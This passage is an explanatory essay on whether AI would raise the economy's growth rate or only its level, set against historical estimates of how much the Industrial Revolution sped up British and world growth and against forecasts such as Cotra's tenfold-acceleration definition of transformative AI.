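# Would an AI revolution speed up economic growth or only make the economy larger?

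## What the comparison with the Industrial Revolution claims, and the growth terms it uses

The Industrial Revolution was the change from hand tools, animal power and small workshops to machines, coal and factories. Historians usually place it in Britain between about 1760 and 1830, and over the next two centuries the countries that industrialised became many times richer. Economists and AI researchers now compare artificial intelligence with it. In July 2026 more than 200 of them, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a short statement warning that AI could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame".

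Turning that sentence into a forecast requires a further assumption. Suppose the world economy grows by about 3% a year today. A forecaster who thinks AI will multiply the growth rate by as much as industry did might forecast 30% a year, and an economy of 100 would then reach about 70,000 in 25 years. Another, who thinks AI will add about as many percentage points as industry did, might forecast 5%, and the same economy would reach about 340. Both forecasts fit the phrase "like the Industrial Revolution", but the first economy ends up about 200 times larger than the second. The signatories don't share a number either. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes their broad agreement to the organisers having kept the text "tight and vague". One signatory, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, had estimated in 2024 that AI would raise US output by only 0.9% to 1.6%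 over ten years. He isn't contradicting himself, since the statement concerns what could happen if AI becomes radically more powerful, but his signature doesn't indicate the size of the effect.

### Levels and growth rates

Most of the confusion comes from mixing up an economy's size with its growth rate. Output is the value of all the goods and services an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and gross world product for the world. The level of output is the amount produced in a given year, and the growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. Total output and output per person grow at different rates when the population changes. If total output grows by 3% while the population grows by 1%, output per person grows by only about 2%.

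Differences between percentages are measured in percentage points. A rise in growth from 2% to 3% can be described as a rise of one percentage point or as a rise of 50%. The increment is the absolute amount that the economy adds in a year. An economy of 100 growing at 3% a year adds 3 in the first year. Fifty years later, at the same rate, it adds about 13. Growth rates are also easier to picture as doubling times. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3%, and in about 2.6 years at 30%.

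Two hypothetical cases show how AI could affect that economy of 100. In the first, AI makes everything 20% more productive at once, and growth then continues at 3%. In the second, AI brings no immediate gain, but growth rises to 4% and stays there.

| Years from now | 3% growth, no AI | One-time 20% gain, then 3% | No initial gain, then 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| 10 | 134 | 161 | 148 |
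| 19 | 175 | 210 | 211 |
| 50 | 438 | 526 | 711 |
| 100 | 1,922 | 2,306 | 5,050 |

The one-time gain is a level effect, meaning that output is permanently higher than it would have been but growth returns to its old rate. The rise to 4% is a growth effect, meaning that output grows faster for as long as the effect lasts. The two paths cross when 120 × 1.03^t = 100 × 1.04^t, which gives t = ln 1.2 / ln(1.04/1.03), or about 19 years. The economy with the level effect is larger until then, but after a century the economy growing at 4% is more than twice its size.

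Real gains arrive gradually, which makes a one-time gain harder to distinguish from a lasting acceleration. If the 20% gain were spread evenly over ten years, growth in that decade would be about 4.9% a year, and anyone watching the annual figures would mistake that economy for the one with the lasting acceleration.

Economists often look for the effect of a technology in total factor productivity (TFP) as well as in output. They treat output as the joint product of labour, capital (machines, buildings, software) and a remainder that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. That remainder is TFP, and it serves as a measure of technology and efficiency. In the standard approximation:

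growth of output ≈ growth of TFP + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, often put at about a third. If capital grows by 3% and labour by 1%, together they account for about 1.7 percentage points of output growth. If output grew by 3%, the remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth. Like output, TFP has both a level and a growth rate, so "AI will raise productivity" is as ambiguous as "AI will raise output".

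The US president's Council of Economic Advisers argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) that growth in rich countries comes mainly from TFP, and that it comes with a delay. Much of the productivity gain of the 1990s grew out of investments that firms had made in the 1970s and 1980s. The historical half of the paper is about growth rates, since the "Great Divergence" is the period when industrialising countries began to grow faster than the rest, but the forecasts are nearly all about levels. The council tabulated nine estimates of what AI will do to GDP. Eight are one-time gains, from Acemoglu's figure of around 1% up to 45% after ten years. The ninth, the economist Robin Hanson's estimate for AI that can do every human task, is growth of 45% *a year*. The council explains the difference in a note under the table. After ten years, a one-time gain of 45% makes the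 economy 1.45 times as large as it would otherwise have been, while growth of 45% a year makes it about 41 times as large as it was at the start.

### How the comparison entered AI forecasting

Much of the present usage goes back to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its staff wanted to know which causes could matter most, and the largest potential gains they had discussed in US policy were worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky thought that for some causes one should start by asking whether the development in question could compare with the most significant ones in history. He expected the answer to be no for most causes, but thought AI might compare with the arrival of farming and the arrival of industry. He thought two such changes in about 10,000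 years were enough that nobody should dismiss a third as impossible.

So he defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He conceded that this left much room for judgment, and added a more detailed definition that AI could meet in any of three ways. It could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing another technology that drives such a transition. It could perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016. Or it could be the main driver of the transition itself, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more.

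None of it mentions a growth rate. Two of the three routes lead back to the phrase "comparable to". The one about jobs describes what machines can do, and predicting the path of output from that requires a theory of growth. Karnofsky's wording elsewhere in the essay supports both readings. He chose the two revolutions because they brought "fundamental, permanent changes in the nature of civilization", which sounds like a matter of size. But one of his examples of transformative AI is a system that speeds up technological progress by an amount comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and a speedup is a change in a rate.

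The Center for the Governance of AI still reused the definition in 2018, according to *Transformative AI*, an encyclopedia entry by plex, Yaakov T and Worley on the AI Alignment Forum. The entry also explains that "transformative AI" refers to what a system does to the world, while "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" refer to what a system can do. A forecaster can therefore leave aside whether machines think like people, but somebody has to decide how large an effect counts. The definition had no numerical threshold until later, when Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, set it at a roughly tenfold rise in the growth rate.

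### Six measures of a large change

Before that, Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered Open Philanthropy's definition misunderstood it, getting even the rough size of the change wrong. He thought this was understandable. He suspected that part of the cause was the constant talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds like the same idea but usually refers to something much smaller. To show what his colleagues meant, he charted six measures of human welfare and power across recorded history.

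Muehlhauser gives the data and reasoning in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, a personal project that grew out of his work. He listed aspects of a good life, then looked for related measures that scholars had estimated back to 1000 BCE. For health he used life expectancy at birth. For material welfare he used GDP per person and the share of people in extreme poverty. He used three more measures to represent people's power to live as they want: the energy they capture per day in food, fuel and raw materials, the share of them who live in a democracy, and "war-making capacity", a score devised by the historian Ian Morris. War-making capacity is an odd measure of welfare, but Muehlhauser defended it as a proxy for technology in general, arguing that a society able to fly bombs across the world in hours can also move people and goods that fast.

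All six curves are nearly flat for almost three thousand years, then turn sharply shortly after 1800. Before industry, average world life expectancy varied by perhaps five years; its highest point by 2000 was about 36 years above the pre-industrial peak. For comparison, Muehlhauser noted that a universal cure for cancer would add less than three years to life expectancy in the United States. World GDP per person, in the economist Brad DeLong's estimates in 1990 dollars, stayed between about 90 and 200 until 1800, then reached 300 by 1850, 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000. The Black Death killed almost a tenth of humanity by Muehlhauser's estimate, but neither it, the Scientific Revolution nor the world wars changed the curves comparably.

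The data are rougher than the curves make them look. Morris's figures cover only the leading regions of East and West, the democracy data start in 1800, and there is no long-run series for happiness or the quality of social life. Muehlhauser also thought it "quite plausibly wrong" that the Industrial Revolution was the main cause of everything that turned upward after it. Still, these errors are unlikely to remove so large a contrast, and he seems right that "transformative AI" in Open Philanthropy's sense means something far bigger than the arrival of the personal computer.

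The chart does not show which feature of the change AI is supposed to match. It plots levels, such as years of life and dollars per head, on linear axes, which make growth rates very hard to read. An economy that grew by a steady 1% a year for 3,000 years would trace much the same shape, because it would multiply about sevenfold in its last two centuries and so squeeze the first 2,800 years into the bottom seventh of the page. DeLong's figures do contain a change of pace (the rise from 679 to 6,539 works out at about 2.3% a year, far above any lasting rate before 1800), but it has to be calculated. For two of the six measures, a permanently higher growth rate would not make sense, because the share of people in democracies cannot pass 100% and the share in extreme poverty cannot fall below zero. Muehlhauser measured the size of the change as a difference in level, 36 years of life against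 five, but he called it a "trajectory change", which refers to slope. His note therefore establishes the magnitude that Open Philanthropy had in mind, but not whether it applies to levels or growth rates.

Open Philanthropy gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, but Muehlhauser explained in a footnote to the note that the effects need not have arrived by then. Developments in AI might only have "locked in" the effects, much as the eventual outcome of the Industrial Revolution may have been all but certain by 1810, when most of it still lay ahead. On DeLong's figures, world GDP per person in 1850 was still less than a twentieth of what it would be in 2000, so economic data from 1810 would have shown very little of that outcome. A forecast that transformative AI will exist by some date is therefore not a forecast of GDP for that date.

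In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four definitions then in use and objected that none made clear what would count. Allan Dafoe, for example, had written of AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", without saying what counts as radical. They granted that Karnofsky's definition at least referred to real events, but wrote that it was "still far from obvious" what it would mean for AI to bring about change comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

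Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone responded by splitting the term. Plain "transformative AI" would match a single general-purpose technology, one that people use across most of the economy and that prompts further inventions, as electricity did. "Radically transformative AI" would match the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Giving the smaller kind of change its own name deals well with the misunderstanding that had bothered Muehlhauser, but it is less useful to anyone who needs a number. They graded transformations by how many areas of life they touch, how basic those areas are, and how "extreme" the change is. They defined "extreme" as very large in magnitude over a short time, which again combines size and speed in one word.

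The comparison can therefore still be read in three ways. On the multiplied-rate reading, AI multiplies today's growth rate by about as much as the Industrial Revolution multiplied the earlier rate. On the similar-rate reading, annual growth with AI either reaches about the same rate as in the Industrial Revolution or rises by about the same number of percentage points. On the similar-gain reading, AI enlarges the economy by about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, measured either in dollars or as a multiple of the starting size.

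## Measuring how much the Industrial Revolution changed growth

Each of these readings requires a historical figure, which may be a factor (the later growth rate divided by the earlier one), a growth rate, a rise in percentage points or a gain in output. None of these figures has a single value, because each depends on whether it covers Britain or the world, whether it uses total output or output per person, and which years count as "before" and "after". Standard data give a factor of 2.6 under one set of choices and 33 under another.

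### Britain during the Revolution

This section starts with Britain because industry took off there and its records are comparatively good. The standard estimates of the 1950s and 1960s, by Walther Hoffmann and by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, implied that growth rose sharply in the late eighteenth century. They gave heavy weight to a few fast-growing industries. Hoffmann, for example, assumed that industries without data had grown at the average pace of those with data, which in effect doubled the weight of cotton and iron. The weights greatly affected the estimates because cotton output grew more than twentyfold between 1770 and 1815, while most other industries grew far less.

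Harley (1982), in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, built new indices and found that industry had grown about a third more slowly than the accepted estimates. Historians know the later level of output better than the earlier one, so slower growth implies higher output at the start. By Harley's indices, mid-eighteenth-century industrial output was nearly twice as high as historians had assumed. Harley estimated that national income grew by about 1.3% a year from 1770 to 1815 and about 2.2% a year from 1815 to 1841, while income per person grew by 0.33% and then 0.86% a year. The growth rate therefore rose by a factor of 1.7 for total income and 2.6 for income per person.

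The economic historian Nicholas Crafts arrived at similarly low figures, and the "Crafts-Harley view" became the standard account. In *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (2021), Crafts reviewed later research and still found a gradual acceleration rather than a "take-off".

Mokyr's *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution* compares the old and new estimates of growth in income per person. Deane and Cole put it at 0.52% a year in 1760–1800 and 1.61% in 1800–1830, whereas Crafts put it at 0.17% and 0.52%. Crafts's rates are both about two-thirds lower, so growth rises by a factor of 3.1 on either set of figures. The revision therefore cuts a forecast based on the similar-rate reading by two-thirds but leaves one based on the multiplied-rate reading unchanged. The multiplied-rate forecast does change if the baseline is 1700–1760, because the factor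 is then 3.7 on Deane and Cole's figures and only 1.7 on Crafts's.

Early growth rates are also so small that modest disagreements about data change the factor a lot. Javier Cuenca argued that cotton prices had fallen faster than Crafts and Harley assumed, which would mean output had risen faster. Mokyr notes that Cuenca's correction would raise the growth of total output between 1760 and 1801 from about 1% to about 1.4% a year. Because the population was growing by about 0.8% a year, growth per person would go from roughly 0.2% to 0.6%. If Crafts's estimate of 0.52% for growth per person after 1800 were still right, growth would not have accelerated. Crafts and Harley disputed Cuenca's prices, and few historians would conclude that there was no acceleration.

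### Longer British baselines

The Industrial Revolution was already under way by 1770, so that date is arguably too late for a pre-industrial baseline. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022) uses estimates of output going back to 1270, which Broadberry and his colleagues reconstructed from sources including manorial accounts, probate inventories, farm accounts and customs records. The estimates cover England up to 1700 and Great Britain afterwards. Output per person grew by an average of 0.18% a year between the 1270s and 1700. In the first half of the nineteenth century it grew by 0.74% a year, about four times as fast.

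But the long-run average includes two periods of faster growth. Output per person grew by 0.76% a year in the half-century after the Black Death and by 0.82% a year between the 1650s and 1700, both slightly faster than in the early nineteenth century. Population changes explain this. After the Black Death, total output shrank by 0.30% a year while the population shrank by 1.06%, which left the survivors with more land and equipment each. Between the 1800s and the 1850s, output per person rose even though the population grew by 1.34% a year. Broadberry follows the economist Simon Kuznets in treating growth in both population and output per person as the mark of modern growth, and he argues that the Industrial Revolution was less about growing faster than about avoiding periods of shrinking. If he is right, a ratio of growth rates leaves out much of what changed.

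The eighteenth-century part of this series is also disputed. Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, objects that it shows farm output per head rising between 1750 and 1800, whereas most other estimates show a fall of a quarter or more. The series also implies that Britain produced about 84 pounds of meat per person a year in the 1800s, slightly more than the beef and pork that people in China ate per head in 2018. Evidence on calories and the heights of recruits also points to a decline. When Goldstone substitutes a 25% fall in farm output per head, total output per person grows by 0.20% a year in the late eighteenth century, instead of Broadberry's 0.44%. The later growth rate of 0.74% is then 3.7 times the late-eighteenth-century rate, rather than 1.7 times.

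Even when statistical methods locate the breaks in growth, someone still has to choose which earlier period to compare against. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted a trend that could change slope to the annual data. They found no trend growth per person before the 1660s and two accelerations after that, one before the Industrial Revolution and one after it. Goldstone gives their rates as 0.03% a year before 1663, 0.74% from then until 1707, 0.27% until 1822, and over 1% afterwards. The same analysis therefore gives a factor of about 33, 1.4 or 3.7, depending on which earlier rate 1% is divided by.

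### The world

Most people rely on Angus Maddison's estimates of GDP for the world as a whole, which cover the past two millennia. The website HumanProgress summarises them in 2011 dollars, with average income per person at about $800 in year 1, $1,140 in 1800 and $2,180 in 1900. The annual growth rate over the first eighteen centuries was (1,140/800)^(1/1,799) − 1, or about 0.02%. In the nineteenth century it was about 0.65%, which is 33 times as fast.

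That factor of 33 is based on weak data. Much of Maddison's data for the years before 1870 was informed guesswork, and before the nineteenth century he gave figures for only a few benchmark years. The factor would fall to 24 if the true income in year 1 was $700, and rise to 50 if it was $900. An error of $100 is plausible for an economy that left almost no statistics. Maddison's successors have also revised the figure for 1900 to $2,021, which would lower the factor to about 29.

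The choice of starting year matters as much as the errors do. On Maddison's figures, income was still about $800 in the year 1000, so all the growth before 1800 took place in eight centuries, at about 0.044% a year. Nineteenth-century growth was only 15 times as fast as that. Its ratio to growth in the first thousand years is undefined, because that growth was zero. For a later period, 1900 to 2016, HumanProgress gives growth of 1.72% a year, which is 87 times the average for the years up to 1800. One could defend that number if the Industrial Revolution means the whole change from the ancient economy to the modern one.

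Total world output depends on population as well as output per person. Round figures of 250 million people in year 1, 1 billion in 1800 and 1.6 billion in 1900 imply that total output grew by about 0.1% a year before 1800 and 1.1% a year in the nineteenth century, so the growth rate rose by a factor of about 12.

| Measure | "Before" (growth per year) | "After" (growth per year) | Factor | Rise in points | Data |
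|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, total | 1770–1815 (1.3%) | 1815–1841 (2.2%) | 1.7 | 0.9 | Harley |
| Britain, per person | 1770–1815 (0.33%) | 1815–1841 (0.86%) | 2.6 | 0.53 | Harley |
| England, then Britain, total | 1270s–1700 (0.22%) | 1800s–1850s (2.08%) | 9.5 | 1.86 | Broadberry |
| England, then Britain, per person | 1270s–1700 (0.18%) | 1800s–1850s (0.74%) | 4.1 | 0.56 | Broadberry |
| England, then Britain, per person | 1650s–1700 (0.82%) | 1800s–1850s (0.74%) | 0.9 | −0.08 | Broadberry |
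| Britain, per person | 1700–1750s (0.19%) | 1800s–1850s (0.74%) | 3.9 | 0.55 | Broadberry |
| World, total | 1–1800 (0.1%) | 1800–1900 (1.1%) | 12 | 1.0 | HumanProgress, with round population figures |
| World, per person | 1–1800 (0.02%) | 1800–1900 (0.65%) | 33 | 0.63 | HumanProgress |
| World, per person | 1000–1800 (0.044%) | 1800–1900 (0.65%) | 15 | 0.61 | HumanProgress |
| World, per person | 1–1800 (0.02%) | 1900–2016 (1.72%) | 87 | 1.70 | HumanProgress |

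Switching from output per person to total output can raise or lower the factor by which growth sped up. In the long English series, it more than doubles the factor, because the population hardly grew between the 1270s and 1700 and then grew very fast. In the world data, it cuts the factor by almost two-thirds, because population had been growing for centuries while incomes barely moved.

The rise in percentage points varies much less than the factor. In five of the seven per-person rows, the rise is between 0.5 and 0.65 points, while the factors in those rows range from 2.6 to 33. The factor is calculated by dividing by the earlier growth rate, which is close to zero, so a small error in that rate can change the factor a lot but changes the rise only slightly.

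Whether the gains look similar also depends on the dates chosen. In the Crafts-Harley figures, British output was about five times as large in 1861 as in 1760, but output per person was only about 1.65 times as large. World income per person grew by a factor of 1.9 over the nineteenth century and by a factor of more than 11 between 1800 and 2008.

### Productivity and the escape from land

Growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which leaves out the gains from extra machines and schooling, sped up much less than growth in output per person. In Broadberry's accounts, growth of British output per person rose from 0.34% a year between the 1690s and the 1830s to 1.11% between the 1830s and the 1860s, a factor of 3.3. TFP growth rose from 0.31% to 0.36%, and most of the acceleration in output per person came from capital and education.

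The most thorough recent attempt to measure productivity over the whole period is by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*. They did not start from estimates of output. They used wages and population in England from 1250 to 1870, which are among the best-recorded economic series that reach so far back. Their basic equation is

w = φ + a − αl

where w is the logarithm of the real wage, l the logarithm of the number of workers, a the logarithm of productivity, and φ a constant. Because the amount of land is fixed, each extra worker has less of it to work with, and wages fall. The size of α determines how steeply they fall.

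The method relies on the plague to separate the effect of population on wages from the effect of productivity. Between 1300 and 1450, England's population halved and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. This suggests that productivity had not grown, because growth should have raised wages for the same number of people. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated α, which measures how much wages fall as the number of workers grows, by comparing wages and population in the 1340s and the 1360s, before and after the Black Death. They got 0.70, which means that 10% more workers would lower wages by about 7%. The method then treats any change in wages that population does not explain as a change in productivity.

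Their fuller model adds capital, lets population growth respond to income, and allows land to become less important after 1760. The change to land affects the results most. In the simple version, productivity grows by 4% per decade between 1600 and 1810 and by 19% per decade after that. Adding capital lowers the rates to 3% and 16%. Allowing land to become less important lowers them further, to 2% and 5%, or about 0.2% and 0.5% a year. Productivity growth therefore increases by a factor of 2.5, compared with about 5 in the simpler versions.

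Land lost importance because of coal. Before steam power, nearly all energy came from draught animals, human muscle and firewood, which all need fields or forests. Energy use in England and Wales rose more than tenfold between 1700 and 1850, and coal supplied almost the entire increase. If farmland had remained as important as before, the growing numbers of workers and machines competing for it should have driven rents up sharply. Rents rose only modestly. From this, Bouscasse and colleagues infer that the elasticity of output with respect to land fell from 0.54 before the Revolution to 0.29 by 1860. In other words, 10% more land would once have raised output by about 5%, and a century later by about 3%. (Some writers on AI ask whether machines could replace labour as coal replaced land.)

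The paper attributes much of the faster growth of the Industrial Revolution to a change in what production required, and less of it to productivity. By the paper's own account, this label depends partly on how detailed a model one wants, since the simpler versions count the switch to coal as productivity. The economy is the same either way, but a forecaster who takes "the productivity acceleration of the Industrial Revolution" from the paper needs to know whether it includes the switch to coal.

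The estimates also have wide margins of error. In the preferred version, the 95% range for productivity growth is 1% to 4% per decade between 1600 and 1800 and 3% to 8% after 1810, so the two ranges overlap. Allowing for changes in the number of days people worked raises the central estimates to 3% and 6%. The starting date is uncertain too. The most likely decade is 1600, but the simple version gives only a 60% chance that growth began before 1640. The central estimate of zero growth before 1600 is also compatible with very slow growth. The economist Michael Kremer's estimates of world population imply productivity growth of about 0.4% per decade between 1200 and 1500, which is well within the paper's margin of error. The 5% growth per decade of the early nineteenth century is about 12 times that rate, but the increase can't be expressed as a multiple if earlier growth was exactly zero.

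### A series of steps

Estimates of how much the Industrial Revolution raised growth depend mainly on which years are compared, because growth rose in several steps. In England, productivity growth began around 1600 and sped up around 1810, but growth in output per person reached 1% a year only after the 1820s. *What Was the Industrial Revolution?* likewise places the shift to lasting growth of 1% to 2% per person in Britain and the United States "at some point in the first half of the 19th century". World income per person grew 2.6 times as fast after 1900 as it had in the nineteenth century. A comparison that spans one step usually shows growth rising by a factor of two to five. One that spans all the steps shows a factor in the tens, but that increase took about three centuries. A forecast that AI will produce the full increase within a few decades therefore also assumes a much faster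 acceleration, which needs support from other evidence.

Mokyr uses simple arithmetic to show why a sudden jump in growth was unlikely. Suppose a modern sector makes up 10% of the economy and grows by 4% a year, while the traditional 90% grows by 1%. The whole economy then grows by 1.3%. Growth rises to only 1.39% after ten years and takes about 75 years to reach 2.5%, when the two sectors are equal in size. Each sector's growth rate stays constant, so overall growth accelerates only because the modern sector becomes a larger share of the economy.

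Growth accelerated in some British industries decades before it did in the national figures. Between 1700–1760 and 1760–1800, annual growth rose from 1.37% to 7.57% in cotton and from 0.60% to 4.10% in iron, but only from 1.25% to 1.44% in linen. On Crafts's figures, annual growth in national income per person fell from 0.3% to 0.17% between the same periods.

### Common errors

Total output and output per person are easy to mix up. Population growth accounted for 1.34 points of Britain's 2.08% growth in total output in the early nineteenth century, or nearly two-thirds. Dividing that 2.08% by the earlier per-person rate of 0.18% gives a factor of almost 12, which is higher than the correct factor for either measure. Multiplying today's growth in total world output by a factor from per-person data also mixes the two measures.

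Comparing a leading country with the world causes a larger error. Harley's estimate of 0.86% annual growth for Britain after 1815 is about 44 times Maddison's world average before 1800, but most of that ratio reflects a gap between a rich, well-organised economy and everyone else that existed before the steam engine. Leading economies had grown quickly in earlier centuries too. Goldstone reports that output per person in Holland rose by about 56% between the 1540s and the 1590s, or 0.9% a year, and that two centuries later it was only 4% higher than in the 1590s. This growth barely shows in the world average. Calculating how many times faster Britain grew therefore requires a British baseline, and using the result to forecast world growth also requires an assumption about how fast the technology will spread.

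The largest estimates of how much growth sped up come from treating the past as stagnant. The St. Louis Fed's *Fruit of the Boom* (2026), an essay for students, gives the usual account that British GDP per person had "no significant improvement" for close to 800 years and then soared. This is a fair description of a chart, but it doesn't work as a baseline, because any positive growth rate is infinitely faster than zero. Broadberry's estimate for 1086 to 1700 is 0.13% a year, enough to more than double output per person over the period. Against that baseline, Britain's growth of 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870 was 3.7 times as fast.

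## Turning the comparison into numbers

Each of the three readings can be written as a short formula and applied to the same example economy. Let Y be output today, g today's growth rate, T the number of years ahead, h₀ the growth rate before the Industrial Revolution, and h₁ the rate during or after it. As before, the example economy has an output of 100 and grows by 3% a year, but the horizon is now 25 years. If AI changes nothing, its output reaches 100 × 1.03^25, or about 209.

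Some of the calculations also need a figure for total output growth during the Industrial Revolution. Harley's growth rates compound to a 3.1-fold rise in British output between 1770 and 1841. It is therefore reasonable to assume that output roughly tripled over the conventional eighty years from 1760 to 1840, which works out to 3^(1/80) − 1, or about 1.4% a year.

### The three readings as formulas

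On the multiplied-rate reading, a forecaster multiplies today's growth rate by the historical factor:

output after T years = Y × (1 + g × h₁/h₀)^T

If industry multiplied growth by ten and AI does the same, growth rises to 30% a year and the economy reaches about 70,600. If the multiple is 2.3, growth rises to 6.9% a year and the economy reaches about 530.

The similar-rate reading has two versions. Growth with AI may equal the rate of the Industrial Revolution:

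output after T years = Y × (1 + h₁)^T

or it may rise by as many percentage points as it rose then:

output after T years = Y × (1 + g + h₁ − h₀)^T

At 1.4% a year, output reaches only 142, about a third less than with no AI. That would be a slowdown, so people who expect AI to bring "growth like the Industrial Revolution" can hardly mean this rate. Adding one percentage point, about the rise in the world data, gives growth of 4% a year and output of 267.

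The multiplied-rate reading magnifies errors in the historical data far more than the similar-rate reading does. The estimates of total output from Harley, Broadberry and Maddison's world figures give factors between 1.7 and 12, which the multiplied-rate formula turns into outputs between about 350 and 218,000. The same estimates give rises of between 0.9 and 1.86 points, which the similar-rate formula turns into outputs between 260 and 328.

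On the similar-gain reading, the forecaster matches an amount instead of a rate. If the amount is in dollars, call it D:

output after T years = Y × (1 + g)^T + D

D is tiny. HumanProgress's income figures and a population of 1 billion imply that world output was about $1.1 trillion in 1800. At the nineteenth century's average growth rate, it would have reached about $1.8 trillion by 1840, or roughly $2 trillion in 2019 dollars. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) uses a figure of about $135 trillion for world output in 2020, so a year of 3% growth adds about $4 trillion. Even if everything the world produced in 1840 had been new since 1760, it would equal only half a year's growth today. In the example, D is therefore at most 1.5, and the economy reaches 211 instead of 209.

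Britain's own gain was far smaller. The 1841 census counted about 18.5 million people in Great Britain. Suppose, generously, that each produced $5,000 a year in today's money, or about $90 billion in total. Tripling output to reach that total would have added about $60 billion, which the world economy now adds in less than a week.

If the amount is a multiple m of the starting size, the natural thing to ask is how long an ordinary economy takes to match it:

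years needed = ln m / ln(1 + g)

An economy growing at 3% a year triples in about 37 years. At today's growth rate, the economy therefore repeats the proportional gain of the Industrial Revolution in less than half the time it took, with no acceleration.

This arguably credits AI with growth that would have happened anyway, and the historical tripling has the same problem. If Britain had grown from 1760 to 1840 at the 0.22% a year that Broadberry estimates for England before 1700, output would have risen by about 19%. On that assumption, the Industrial Revolution made the economy about 2.5 times as large as it would otherwise have been. If AI did the same within 25 years, the economy in the example would reach about 527.

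| Reading | Assumption | Growth per year | Output after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect of AI | | 3% | 209 |
| Multiplied rate | Ten times today's rate | 30% | 70,600 |
| Multiplied rate | 2.3 times today's rate | 6.9% | 530 |
| Similar rate | Same rate as Britain, 1760–1840 | 1.4% | 142 |
| Similar rate | One point more than today | 4% | 267 |
| Similar gain | Same gain in dollars | 3%, plus a one-time gain | 211 at most |
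| Similar gain | Output triples, from all causes | 3% | 209 (300 after 37 years) |
| Similar gain | Output 2.5 times what it would have been | 6.9% on average | 527 |

Two rows based on different readings give almost the same result, 530 and 527, only because the table stops at 25 years. After 50 years, the economy reaches about 2,800 if growth stays at 6.9%, but about 1,100 if AI has made its one-time contribution and growth has gone back to 3%.

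The formulas also assume that growth changes overnight. If growth climbed evenly from 3% to 30% over the 25 years, the economy would end at about 4,300 instead of 70,600, so a forecast of "30% growth" needs to include when that growth begins.

### A tenfold acceleration

The best-known use of the multiplied-rate reading is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, her 2020 attempt to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. Cotra took Karnofsky's idea of an impact as profound as the Industrial Revolution's and put it into figures. She reasoned that world output grew by roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 and roughly 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. By analogy, she defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. The world economy was growing by 2% to 3% a year, so such software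 would have to raise growth to 20% to 30%. The world economy would then more than double within four years of the software's development.

Cotra's two historical rates match the world data well. But they are 150 years apart, while a doubling within four years leaves growth almost no time to speed up.

The forecast also depends more on how the historical increase is read than on the historical figures themselves. Going from 0.1% to 1% adds 0.9 percentage points, while going from 3% to 30% adds 27, thirty times as many. Someone who accepted all of Cotra's historical figures but added 0.9 points to 3% instead of multiplying it by ten would forecast growth of 3.9%.

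The condition about profitable use means that the definition describes what software could do for growth, even if regulation or slow adoption may keep that growth from happening. Cotra likewise spoke of systems "capable of causing" a tenfold acceleration in the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Her colleague Tom Davidson's shorter version, in Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, omits the condition and refers to AI that "drives" world output to grow at about 20% to 30% a year. A world with extraordinary AI and 5% growth doesn't have transformative AI by Davidson's definition, but it might by Cotra's. Her forecast is cautious in a similar way, since its median date of 2052 is for when someone could afford the computation to train such a system.

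It is also unclear when software counts as the cause. Growth of 30% a year would presumably require new power stations, factories and robots too, and economists would argue about how much each contributed, as they still argue about the contribution of steam.

Davidson used the term "explosive growth" for a world economy that doubles every two to three years, which means growing by 26% to 41% a year. At 20%, the lower end of Cotra's range, the economy doubles every 3.8 years. The example then reaches about 9,500 after 25 years, less than a seventh of the 70,600 it reaches at 30%.

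Some economists arrive at the same range without using a historical factor. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines transformative AI as algorithms that let machines do every economically valuable task better than people can. Once labour is no longer scarce, output could grow about as fast as the stock of computing power, which the paper says has historically grown by 20% to 30% a year. The paper also quotes Karnofsky's definition, but its growth figure comes from Moore's law (the long-run trend of falling cost and rising performance in computer chips). Its agreement with Cotra's figure is therefore something of a coincidence. If chips improved at 10% a year, this argument would give 10% growth, while Cotra's definition would still require 20% to 30%.

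### Smaller multiples

Ye and colleagues used "industrial revolution" to mean far less. They added an AI sector to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate, and compared two kinds of AI. The first resembles earlier information technology, and the second sets off a new industrial revolution. In the model, world output per person grows by 1.8% a year in 2100 without AI, 2.1% with the first kind, and 4.1% with the second, which is about 2.3 times the rate without AI.

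They had little direct evidence for the revolutionary case, so they derived it from three past accelerations. For the first, they used the factor of 2.5 that Bouscasse and colleagues found for English productivity growth. For the other two, they calculated from Maddison's figures that growth in world output per person rose from 0.54% to 1.20% a year with the technologies of 1870 to 1914, a factor of 2.24, and from 1.20% to 2.50% with the digital technologies since 1970, a factor of 2.08.

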